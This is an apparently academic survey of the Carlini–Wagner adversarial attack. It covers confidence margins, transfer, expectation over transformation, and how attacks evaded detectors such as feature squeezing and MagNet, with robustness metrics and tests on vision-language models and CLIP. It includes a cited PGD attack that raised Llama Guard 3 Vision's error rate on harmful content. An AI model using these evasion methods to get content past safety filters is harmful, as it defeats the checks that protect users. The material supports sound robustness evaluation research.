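The original attack is still a good choice when the images are small, the target class matters and there is plenty of time. The full nine-step search is practical on MNIST-sized images, where it found slightly closer examples than DDN did. A short DDN run can shorten the search. In the linear example, c* equals 2d*/‖g‖, so the distance DDN finds and the gradient of the logit gap give a starting estimate for c. Starting near that value instead of at 0.001 could save several runs.

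This attack is also the natural choice for checking a result that someone else obtained with it. The evaluator should then match the original library and settings as well as the attack's name.

The objective is also easy to extend. If a defence includes a detector that rejects suspicious images, an evaluator can add a term that penalises detection without changing the rest of the attack. DDN and FMN adjust their radius according to whether one condition holds, so adding a second goal takes more thought.

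The Carlini–Wagner attack can also be used in a pool of attacks, although the ensembles proposed in 2026 leave it out. Marro and Lombardi found that three attacks (Carlini–Wagner, the Brendel attack and an iterative gradient sign method) predicted the exact MNIST distances almost as well as the full pool of seven. No attack in AttackBench scored 100% for optimality. Running both DDN and a well-implemented Carlini–Wagner attack, then keeping the closer example for each image, can tighten the upper bound on the minimum distance and will never loosen it.

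## What happens to minimal examples outside the test

A truly minimal adversarial example is very easy to undo. With κ = 0, it lies on the decision boundary, where the target's logit equals or barely exceeds the next highest. A small change to the image or the model can then restore the original label. Such changes are normal outside a test, where software compresses and resizes images, people print and photograph them, and operators retrain their models or add detectors.

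### What a lead in logits buys

In the linear example from the search for c, the target starts m = 4 behind, the gradient of the logit gap has length ‖g‖ = 2, and the shortest successful change has length 2. If the target has to lead by κ, the length becomes

s = (m + κ)/‖g‖

The lead therefore costs κ/‖g‖ in extra distortion. How much protection it buys depends on what happens to the image afterwards.

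An adversarial example needs only slightly more distortion to withstand random noise. Suppose every pixel receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The logit gap then varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. This noise undoes an example on the boundary about half the time. With κ = 0.4, it undoes the example about 2% of the time, and the size of the change grows from 2 to 2.2.

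Processing that weakens the change requires a larger change to begin with. If a filter removes half of the change's effect on the logits, the change has to be twice as long, which requires κ = 4.

A different model can cost more still, because its gradient usually points in another direction. Let θ be the angle between the two models' gradients, and suppose the models are otherwise alike. A change of length s along the first gradient closes the second model's gap by only s‖g‖ cos θ, so it needs a length of 2/cos θ:

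| Disturbance | κ needed | Length of change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| Noise of 0.1 per pixel, 98% survival | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Filter that halves the effect | 4 | 4 |
| Second model, cos θ = 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Second model, cos θ = 0.1 | 36 | 20 |

If the gradients are at right angles, no κ is high enough to make the example robust. Otherwise, robustness requires extra distortion, ranging from a few percent to more than an image can hold.

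### Transfer to another model

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model that the attack didn't use. In their 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner measured transfer between two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. They attacked one network with κ between 0 and 40 and ran the resulting examples on the other. The transfer rate rose about linearly until κ reached 20, then levelled off near 100%.

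They repeated the test with a defensively distilled network as the second model. This time they needed κ = 40 to reach what they describe as 100% transfer, although the labels on their plot stop at 0.8, so the true rate may be a little lower. Either way, the attack broke distillation a second time, without using the distilled network's gradients. They recommend testing any defence this way, by making high-confidence examples on an undefended model and checking whether they transfer to the defended one. The evaluator should try a range of κ, because a failure to transfer at κ = 0 is weak evidence of robustness.

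The 2016 paper doesn't report how much distortion each κ required. Carlini and Wagner later measured the distortion needed for transfer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). With the MNIST training data again split in half, their transfer attack succeeded 98% of the time at a mean L2 distance of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for an attack with full access. On CIFAR-10, transferable examples needed about four times the distortion of ordinary ones. Some of the extra distortion is probably unnecessary, because an attacker who can't see the second model has to choose a κ large enough for the hardest images, which changes most of the others more than they need.

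These were small networks, and the two MNIST models had the same design. A κ of 20 is no guide to targeted transfer between large image models, whose designs and training data can differ much more. In the linear example, the required distortion rises quickly as the gradients become less aligned. With large image models, the second model also has to pick the same wrong class from many more classes.

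### What image processing removes

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a blur that replaced each pixel with the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood made 80% of low-confidence Carlini–Wagner examples no longer adversarial. Raising the confidence parameter κ enough for the examples to stay adversarial after the blur tripled their distortion.

Blurring works so well because it averages out changes that alternate between neighbouring pixels. Suppose the attack brightens and darkens alternate pixels by 0.1, in a chessboard pattern. Each 3 × 3 neighbourhood contains five changes of one sign and four of the other, so the average change is 0.1/9, or about 0.011. The blur removes 89% of this pattern, but it would hardly affect a change that brightened a whole region evenly.

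Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, measured how often simple processing brings back the correct label. They tried median filters, which replace each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and coarser brightness scales with 2 levels for MNIST and 16 for colour images. The table shows the share of images classified correctly after an L2 Carlini–Wagner attack that targeted the next class in the list:

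| Processing | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 83% | 84% | 84% |
| 2 × 2 median filter | 51% | 87% | 81% |

The targeted attack may have failed even more often, since some of the remaining images could have received a third label. These examples weren't minimal, either. Xu and colleagues had used κ = 10, according to Sharma and Chen's *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018).

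Cruder attacks withstood the median filter better. On CIFAR-10, the filter restored the correct label for only 38% of examples from the fast gradient sign method, which had three times the L2 distortion. The filter also cut the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on ordinary images from 94.8% to 89.3%.

Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Alexey Kurakin and colleagues on JPEG compression. Compression at quality 10 out of 100, which visibly damages a photograph, undid at most 30% of the successful fast gradient sign examples. Those examples changed pixels by up to 16 of the 256 levels. A typical change in Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet examples is about half a level, so the same compression almost certainly undoes a larger share of minimal examples.

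Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, so it should remove fine patterns much as a blur does. Printing an image and photographing the print adds uneven lighting, colour errors and a change of angle. Carlini and Wagner cite earlier work in which adversarial examples survived being photographed, but minimal ones might not.

### Optimising over transformations

Raising κ makes the change larger without making it better suited to the processing. The alternative is to include the processing in the objective. This is simple for a known blur, such as averaging over 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, because the blur acts as another layer at the front of the network and the attack can run directly on the combined network. When Carlini and Wagner did this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, the mean distance did not increase.

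An attacker often doesn't know the exact processing in advance, such as the angle from which someone will photograph a print. Anish Athalye and colleagues addressed this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) with expectation over transformation, which looks for one image that works across a whole distribution of transformations. Applied to the Carlini–Wagner attack, the idea gives

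minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · E[f(T(x′))]

where T is a randomly chosen transformation, f is the margin loss and E is the average over the possible choices of T. The attack estimates this average by sampling:

1. Draw a set of transformations, for example 30 combinations of rotation, scale and brightness.
2. Apply each one to the current image and compute its margin loss.
3. Average the losses and update the image with the gradient of the objective.
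4. Draw a new set and repeat.

Step 2 must cut off each loss at −κ before step 3 averages them. Otherwise, a lead of 10 under one rotation could outweigh a deficit of 4 under another. The success check must also change because success on one draw proves little, so the evaluator should test the finished image on fresh draws and report the share on which the attack succeeds.

A small example shows why this works better than raising κ. Suppose an attack can mix a fine pattern of strength a with a smooth pattern of strength b, and the mixture has length √(a² + b²). The target class starts 4 behind the leading class, and the attack reduces the gap to 4 − 2a − b. Blurring weakens only the fine pattern, so the gap after blurring is 4 − 0.2a − b.

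| Attack | a | b | Length | Target's lead, no blur | Target's lead, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, κ = 0 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 1.79 | 0 | −2.88 |
| κ raised to 10.3 | 5.71 | 2.86 | 6.39 | 10.3 | 0 |
| Both cases in the objective | 0.77 | 3.85 | 3.92 | 1.4 | 0 |

Making the example robust by raising κ multiplies the length of the perturbation by 3.6, because the attack keeps adding the fine pattern that the blur removes. If the objective includes both the blurred and unblurred images, the attack switches to the smooth pattern, and the length grows by a factor of only 2.2.

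Athalye and colleagues used the method to make physical objects, treating the rendering of a 3D model as part of T. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes one of them, a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles. The method only covers transformations like those the attacker sampled, so an image optimised for rotations up to 20 degrees may fail at 40.

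### Detectors and the replies to them

A detector only has to reject an altered image, not classify it correctly. Several groups proposed detectors around 2017, and most tested them on attacks that were not designed to evade them. In May 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* examined ten such defences and defeated all of them, though one was much harder to defeat than the rest.

Carlini and Wagner's main technique was to treat "adversarial" as one more class. Suppose a detector returns a number D(x) that is positive when it flags an image. They gave the extra class the logit

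(D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ Z(x)ᵢ

If the largest ordinary logit is 10 and D is 0.5, the extra class has a logit of 15, so the enlarged classifier selects it. If D is −0.5, the extra class has a logit of only 5 and is not selected. An ordinary targeted attack on the enlarged classifier must therefore reach the target class and evade the detector at the same time. The formula assumes that the largest logit is positive, so an evaluator whose model returns log-probabilities must first add a constant to them.

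The table compares how often some of the detectors caught ordinary Carlini–Wagner examples with the mean L2 distance that attacks designed to evade them needed:

| Detector | Ordinary attack detected | L2, no detector | L2, evading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class in the network, MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network, MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
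| Variation under dropout, MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Variation under dropout, CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

A high detection rate against the ordinary attack is almost no indication of how hard a detector is to evade. The first two detectors caught nearly all the examples from that attack, but evading them took only 10% to 13% more distortion. The third also flagged 28% of normal images, so it was hardly usable even without attempts to evade it.

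Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network, and this detector flags images whose predictions vary from run to run. The extra-class method failed against it, as the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The variation is computed from probabilities, so the loss had the same problem of scale as the probability losses in the 2016 comparison. Carlini and Wagner then drew several versions of the network with dropout and added up their margin losses. This is expectation over transformation with random networks in place of random image changes, and it succeeded 98% of the time. They call this detector the only one of the ten defences that they didn't completely break.

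#### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues built a detector from their filters. It classifies the original image and one or more "squeezed" copies, then sums the absolute differences between the original's class probabilities and each copy's. Each sum ranges from 0, for identical predictions, to 2. The detector rejects the image if any sum exceeds a threshold, which they set so that it rejects about 5% of normal training images.

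In May 2017, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* reported detection accuracies of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. The fuller paper tested eleven attacks and detected 98% of successful examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the best detector caught every L2 Carlini–Wagner example but only 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method. Xu and colleagues suspect that their filters work best on small changes, and the gradient sign examples had two to three times as much L2 distortion. But size can't be the whole explanation, because DeepFool made even smaller changes and the detector caught only 77% of its successful examples.

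The first reply came in June 2017, when He, Wei and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, added a smoothed copy of the model to the attack and kept only examples whose score stayed below the threshold. Reducing the brightness levels has no useful gradient, so they left this step out of the gradient calculation and used random restarts to find images that survived it. Their untargeted attack succeeded on every image. The mean L2 distance rose from 1.38 to 4.76 on MNIST and from 0.214 to 0.601 on CIFAR-10.

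The CIFAR-10 figure is odd because the same group needed a distortion of 0.945 to beat the reduction in brightness levels alone. An image that passes the combined test should usually beat that reduction too, so their earlier search probably stopped at a distortion far above the minimum.

Xu and colleagues replied that He and colleagues had used a loose threshold of 0.3076. On their own MNIST model, with a threshold of 0.0029, the same attack succeeded on 68% of images when untargeted, and on 44% or 24% when targeted, depending on the target. When they also clipped every pixel change to 0.3, success fell to 1% or less. Their objection to the threshold is fair, but the clipping test isn't convincing. An L2 attack doesn't limit the change to any single pixel, so clipping its output afterwards is much weaker than searching for an example within the limit.

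In March 2018, Sharma and Chen showed that an attack could get past the detector without including it in the loss. They used Xu and colleagues' models and thresholds and simply raised κ. These are their results for the L2 Carlini–Wagner attack with the next class as the target:

| Dataset | κ | Evaded the detector | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 2.75 |
| MNIST | 20 | 10% | 3.42 |
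| MNIST | 30 | 67% | 3.97 |
| MNIST | 40 | 97% | 4.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0% | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 51% | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 98% | 1.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 4.71 |

The original test had therefore used κ = 10, a setting at which these targeted attacks always failed. Getting past the detector almost every time took 1.8 times as much distortion on MNIST and 5.3 times as much on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, distortion also rose faster than the linear formula predicts. Successive increases of 20 in κ added about 0.5, 1.1 and 2.8 to the distortion.

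Sharma and Chen say their examples have minimal visual distortion, and He and colleagues call a distance of 4.76 on MNIST "still very small". Both descriptions seem generous. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner say that people begin to notice changes to MNIST digits at a distance of 3.81. The attacks on MNIST still worked against feature squeezing, but only with visible changes.

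Sharma and Chen also tried the elastic-net attack, which includes an L1 penalty. At κ = 20 on MNIST, it evaded the detector 65% of the time, compared with 10% for the plain L2 attack. They say it did better in all cases, but the plain attack was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 at κ = 50.

#### MagNet

Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen published *MagNet* in May 2017. It uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. Because they learn only from normal images, they rebuild unusual ones poorly. MagNet rejects an image if the rebuilt version differs too much from it, which is meant to catch large changes. Otherwise it classifies the rebuilt version, because rebuilding is meant to remove small changes. Meng and Chen claimed security only against attackers who don't know the autoencoders' weights.

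In November 2017, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, defeated it under that condition. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (sum of margin losses) + d · (sum of detector losses)

The first sum covers the classifier's output on the image as rebuilt by each autoencoder. Each detector loss is positive only when a local detector would reject the image. A search sets c and d together. The attackers set the local detectors to reject 1% of normal images, ten times the rate in the real defence, so that the examples would pass the real detectors by a comfortable margin.

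The attack got past the defender's own autoencoders 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The mean L2 distance rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. A κ of only 1 was enough, because an example that fools 32 versions of a defence is likely to fool another. Training local copies led to much less distortion than transfer from a single model, which had required a large κ.

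Raising κ worked badly when the attacker didn't know about the defence. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) tried values from 0 to 40 on MNIST, and at best 10% of the L2 Carlini–Wagner examples got past MagNet. At low κ, MagNet's reconstruction of the image removed the adversarial change, and at high κ its detector rejected the image. On CIFAR-10, the highest success rate was 52%.

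The elastic-net attack did much better, again with no knowledge of MagNet. About 90% of its examples got past the defense on MNIST at κ = 15, and about 80% did on CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues credit the L1 penalty, which removes changes to unimportant pixels. They trained their own copy of MagNet and couldn't reproduce the strong results in the original paper, so these rates may overstate how well the attack works.

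Their distortion figures are not a reliable measure of how much distortion the L1 penalty added. For one MNIST setting they list a mean L1 distance of 0.43 and a mean L2 distance of 2.80, but the L1 distance between two images can never be smaller than the L2 distance. The November 2017 figures are a better guide to how much more distortion is needed to evade MagNet, at 37% more on MNIST and 50% more on CIFAR-10.

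## What a smallest distortion says about security

The Carlini–Wagner attack gives a distance for each image, but most published robustness figures are accuracies at a fixed distortion limit, such as "71% correct at an L2 limit of 0.5". The two kinds of figure can rank the same models differently, and many real attackers need neither to minimize distortion nor to keep it under a fixed limit.

### Distances and fixed limits

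A minimum-norm attack produces the whole robustness curve from one run per image, because the evaluator can count how many of the distances it finds exceed any chosen ε. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each point on the curve.

The whole curve matters because two curves can cross. Suppose two models each classify five test images correctly, with these smallest distances:

- Model A: 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0
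- Model B: 0.1, 0.3, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0

| Limit ε | Model A still correct | Model B still correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.1 | 0% | 60% |
| 1.8 | 0% | 20% |

A benchmark at 0.5 puts A ahead by 40 points, and a benchmark at 1.1 puts B ahead by 60.

Averaging doesn't solve the problem. The area under a robustness curve equals the mean distance, because an image at distance d adds to the curve from 0 to d. Model B has the higher mean, 1.04 compared with 0.8 for A, even though changes of size 0.3 defeat B on two images out of five and never defeat A.

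Fixed-budget tests work well when the evaluator already knows how large a change the system must withstand. If that is 8 brightness levels per pixel, accuracy at that limit is the relevant measure, and all the attack's computation can go toward searching within it. Agreed limits also let researchers rank models on the same test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, ranks them by running AutoAttack at one reference limit for each dataset and distance measure. On CIFAR-10, the usual limits are 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞.

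Fixed-budget tests can also take little compute. Ten steps of PGD take 20 passes through the model, while Carlini's original settings take 180,000. But ten steps are a weak attack on many defended models, and stronger fixed-budget tests take far more compute.

### Adversarial Frontiers

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed replacing rankings at a single distortion limit with curves from ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. Their pool has seven solvers: DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD, σ-zero and APGDmin. APGDmin is their own version of APGD and adjusts its radius during the run, much as FMN does. The pool doesn't include the Carlini–Wagner attack. They tested 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images for each model and distance.

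They measured cost in queries, counting each forward or backward pass as one, and built the ensembles as follows:

1. Run every solver on 17 of the models for up to 500 steps (1,000 queries), and record the best distance every 10 queries. Repeat with targeted runs at the nine likeliest wrong classes and, where the solver allows it, from five random starts.
2. Begin with an empty ensemble.
3. Add the run, or the extension of a run, that raises the ensemble's optimality score most per extra query.
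4. Stop at a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

The optimality score is from AttackBench, measured here against the best results from this pool. The other 13 models were not used to choose the ensembles, so they are the fairer test. AutoAttack returns no distances, so the researchers ran it at ten distortion limits per model and joined the points with straight lines.

At 12,000 queries, the ensembles compared with AutoAttack like this on the 13 held-out models:

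| Distance | Optimality score at least as high | At least as strong at the reference limit | Mean accuracy left, relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The L2 ensemble already matched or beat AutoAttack's score on 12 of the 13 models at 4,000 queries. Some of its lead may come from the straight lines drawn between points on the robustness curve. Where the curve flattens towards zero, such a line lies above it and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it was. At the reference limits, which avoid this problem, the ensemble with 4,000 queries was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models. On one ImageNet model it cut accuracy to 16.8%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. For L∞ the two methods are practically equal, since a difference of 0.2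 points is two images in a thousand.

The number of queries AutoAttack uses varies because it stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds. On the held-out models, an L2 test at a single limit took between 372 and 7,006 queries per image. The average was about 4,300, which is roughly what the smallest ensemble needs for a full L2 curve. Testing at a single limit takes far fewer queries than the full curve on weak models and more on strong ones.

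#### What the score can't detect

The optimality score is relative to the pool, so an ensemble with enough queries to run the entire pool must score 100%. All the ensembles' scores would also stay the same if every solver returned distances 10% too long, and researchers found errors of about that size when they checked the Carlini–Wagner attack against exact solvers.

All seven solvers use gradients, so Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't faithfully evaluate models that obfuscate gradients. AutoAttack remains a useful check on such models because it includes the Square attack, which searches at random without gradients.

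They also suggest a way to save compute when comparing a new model with an established one. If the new model's curve after 4,000 queries lies below the old model's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new model, because more queries can only lower its curve. This is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the old model is stronger, because a better attack could lower the old model's curve too.

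#### How stable the rankings are

Scionis and colleagues ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten distortion limits. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, 17 moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under L∞.

Many of those changes in rank probably mean little. At the L2 reference limit, five of the CIFAR-10 models have accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, and the sampling error with 1,000 images is about 1.5 points. The paper reports only one pair of models whose L∞ curves cross beyond the reference limit. Most of the L∞ changes must therefore happen at smaller limits, where a model's accuracy on unaltered images affects the ranking more.

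Two pairs show real crossings:

| Models | Accuracy at the reference limit | Defence Optimality Index |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2: trained against L∞ changes | 71.1% | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L2: trained against L1, L2 and L∞ changes | 58.9% | 60.4 |
| ImageNet, L∞: Rodriguez-Munoz model | 53.9% | 75.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞: Chen model | 45.2% | 74.1 |

The researchers propose the index as an alternative to choosing an ε. It is the area under a model's curve divided by the area for an imaginary model that matches, on each image, the longest distance any tested model reached. Since the area equals the mean distance, the index is a ratio of two means. In both pairs, a lead of 9 to 12 points at the reference limit almost disappears or reverses. The index has the same weakness as model B's mean, because a few very robust images can make up for many fragile ones. Adding a stronger model to the comparison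 also changes the index. I would report it only alongside the curve.

Rankings also depend on the distance metric. The CIFAR-10 model that came first under L∞ was in the bottom half under L0, L1 and L2.

### Whether attackers need small changes or gradients

A model can do well on all these measures and still be easy to attack. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that few realistic attackers have to keep their changes imperceptible. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. Someone uploading a banned picture can crop it or add a border, since nobody will compare it with the original. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, raises a second objection. Most attackers don't have the model's weights, and simple tricks often work without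 them.

Both objections are right about many attackers, but not all. People trying to get a picture past a content filter, for example, usually want viewers to see what it shows, so they have a reason to keep the changes small. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) cites a test of Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's filter for conversations that include images. PGD with changes of up to 8/255 raised the filter's error rate on harmful content from 21% to 70%.

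Keeping a model's weights private doesn't fully protect it either, because adversarial examples can transfer between models. The same paper cites a 2023 study in which attackers without the models' weights used altered images to mislead Google's Bard 22% of the time, GPT-4V 45%, Bing Chat 26% and ERNIE Bot 86%. Those systems are now old.

A more general reply is that an attacker who may change an image in any way may also change it slightly. If a white-box test finds an adversarial example very close to the original image, the model also fails when any change is allowed, although a real attacker might not find that example. But a model that withstands every small change could still fail on a cropped or rotated image.

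A short distance between an input and its adversarial example is good evidence of a flaw in the model, whether or not anyone is likely to exploit it. A long distance is much weaker evidence of security, because it measures only one kind of change and the attack may have missed a closer example.

### Distance and what people see

Simple arithmetic shows how far L0, L2 and L∞ can depart from human perception.

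A handwritten 1 in MNIST might be a white stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and 20 others white, for an L2 distance of √40, or about 6.3, but it is still obviously a 1. Closing the top of an open-topped 4 with a bar of five white pixels can make it pass for a 9, at an L2 distance of only √5, or about 2.2. The harmless change is nearly three times larger in L2 and eight times larger in L0. Both changes have an L∞ distance of 1, because each turns at least one pixel from black to white.

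Two changes with the same L2 distance can also look different. Turning three black pixels white gives an L2 distance of 1.73, and so does changing all 784 pixels by about 16 gray levels. A person would see the first as three bright specks and the second as faint grain.

This causes problems at both ends of a robustness curve. A limit of 2 excludes the shifted 1, so the test misses an ordinary movement that the model should handle. A limit of 3 includes the altered 4, so the attack counts as a success if the model calls it a 9, even though the model is arguably right. Long distances should therefore get less weight than short ones, but a mean distance or the area under the curve gives them more.

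Some recent attacks don't limit an Lp distance. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) deforms images as if the surface had wrinkled, and tests vision-language models, which take an image and text and reply in text. LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 68 to 45, and OpenFlamingo's fell from 45 to 14. An attack that imitates natural light didn't lower LLaVA-1.5's score, and one that adds shadows lowered it by one point. Wrinkles move edges, as the shifted 1 does, so they can produce a large L2 distance in a picture that people still recognise.

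### Tests on vision-language models

Most recent tests of vision-language models use fixed-budget attacks. In December 2025, Fox and colleagues tested two models with public weights, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. They used 500 questions about photographs from VQA v2, a standard question-answering dataset, and altered only the photographs. They ran untargeted PGD for 5 to 30 steps with an L∞ limit, so there was no constant c to tune. They mention the Carlini–Wagner attack only as background and as future work.

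| L∞ limit | LLaVA accuracy | Llama accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Llama's accuracy rises when the distortion limit increases from 8/255 to 128/255. A strong attack can't cause this, because every image within the smaller limit is also within the larger one. The margin of error is 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain part of the rise.

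In the last row, the limit of 255/255 allows any image, yet LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. People can guess some answers without looking at the picture, and the scoring was lenient, since it accepted any answer that contained one of the human answers. Even so, an attacker who can show the model any picture should be able to lower the accuracy further, so the attack was probably weak.

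*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also supports this reading. It ran a multi-stage ensemble of attacks on the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B, at limits of 2/255 and 4/255, and describes the model with its original image encoder as completely vulnerable. By contrast, Fox and colleagues' PGD attack at 2/255 lowered the 13B version's score by only 7 points.

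Llama's smaller drop in accuracy doesn't establish that it is more robust than LLaVA, although Fox and colleagues suggest that it is. Llama's accuracy fell by at most 10.4 points, while LLaVA's fell by 36. But Llama's starting accuracy was far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, probably because of the prompt or other settings, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. At 8/255, Llama lost 23% of its correct answers, compared with 10% for LLaVA.

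#### CLIP and its defences

Many vision-language models use the image encoder from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with one phrase per class. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) names PGD and AutoAttack with an L∞ limit as standard attacks on CLIP.

Without a defence, CLIP has almost no adversarial robustness. In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) cut its average accuracy over 13 datasets from 62.57% to 0.11% with ten steps of PGD at 4/255. Their defence compares the model's internal representation of an image with those of flipped and rotated copies, and corrects the representation if the differences all point the same way. With this defence, accuracy was 80.94% under attack but only about 60% on unaltered images.

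Worst-case accuracy can't be higher than ordinary accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image alone. The 80.94% therefore measures only how the defence handles that particular attack. Su and Balogh acknowledge that their method exploits a flaw in untargeted gradient attacks, and they report lower but "nontrivial" robustness against attacks adapted to it. A robustness curve built from minimum distances can't show higher accuracy under attack than without one, because every image the model already gets wrong has a distance of zero.

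The choice of objective can matter as much as the choice of limit. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) compares its own defence with FARE, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial examples, at 4/255:

| Attack | Contrastive Spectral Rectification | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 62.5% | 48.0% |
| PGD, "cross-modal" objective | 60.3% | 46.2% |
| PGD, targeted | 46.9% | 46.7% |
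| AutoAttack, targeted | 45.0% | 46.3% |

A 14-point lead disappears once the attacks target specific wrong classes. Testing at only one distortion limit can mislead in a similar way. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) finds that defences set up for one attack strength keep losing accuracy as ε grows, and one drops to zero at ε = 8/255.

#### Where the Carlini–Wagner attack appears

Some CLIP papers include an attack labelled "CW". Su and Balogh run theirs at L∞ limits of 1/255 and 4/255, and Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) use 4/255 in *Diversifying Counterattacks*. A fixed limit makes a distance penalty unnecessary, so these attacks are probably PGD with the margin loss, which has no c to tune. Each result is an accuracy at one limit and doesn't give the minimum distance.

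Anyone who runs the original attack on CLIP has to check the scale of its outputs. CLIP compares an image with each phrase by cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. Su and Balogh divide this by a temperature, typically 0.01, before the softmax, while Jiang and colleagues write the softmax without one. The outputs then differ by a factor of 100, and so do the values of c that work. Without the temperature, one class's score can exceed another's by at most 2, so a κ of 5 is impossible to reach.

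In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) tested the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, PGD and AutoAttack on small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These classifiers use attention maps, which set how much weight the model gives to each part of an image, and subtract one map from another to suppress irrelevant detail. With a single such layer, PGD at a limit of 1/255 succeeded on 85% of CIFAR-10 images. Deeper models resisted PGD and AutoAttack better at that limit, but both attacks had high success rates at 4/255 at every depth. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed larger changes to succeed every time on deeper models.

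The paper links to the attack code but doesn't report c, κ or the number of iterations, so a reader can't tell whether the researchers tuned c. Depth may change the size of the logits, which would make a comparison at a fixed c misleading. The PGD and AutoAttack results at 1/255 show the same trend, so the effect of depth is probably real, but its size in L2 distance is uncertain. A repeat of the experiment should include a separate search for c at each depth and report the values found.
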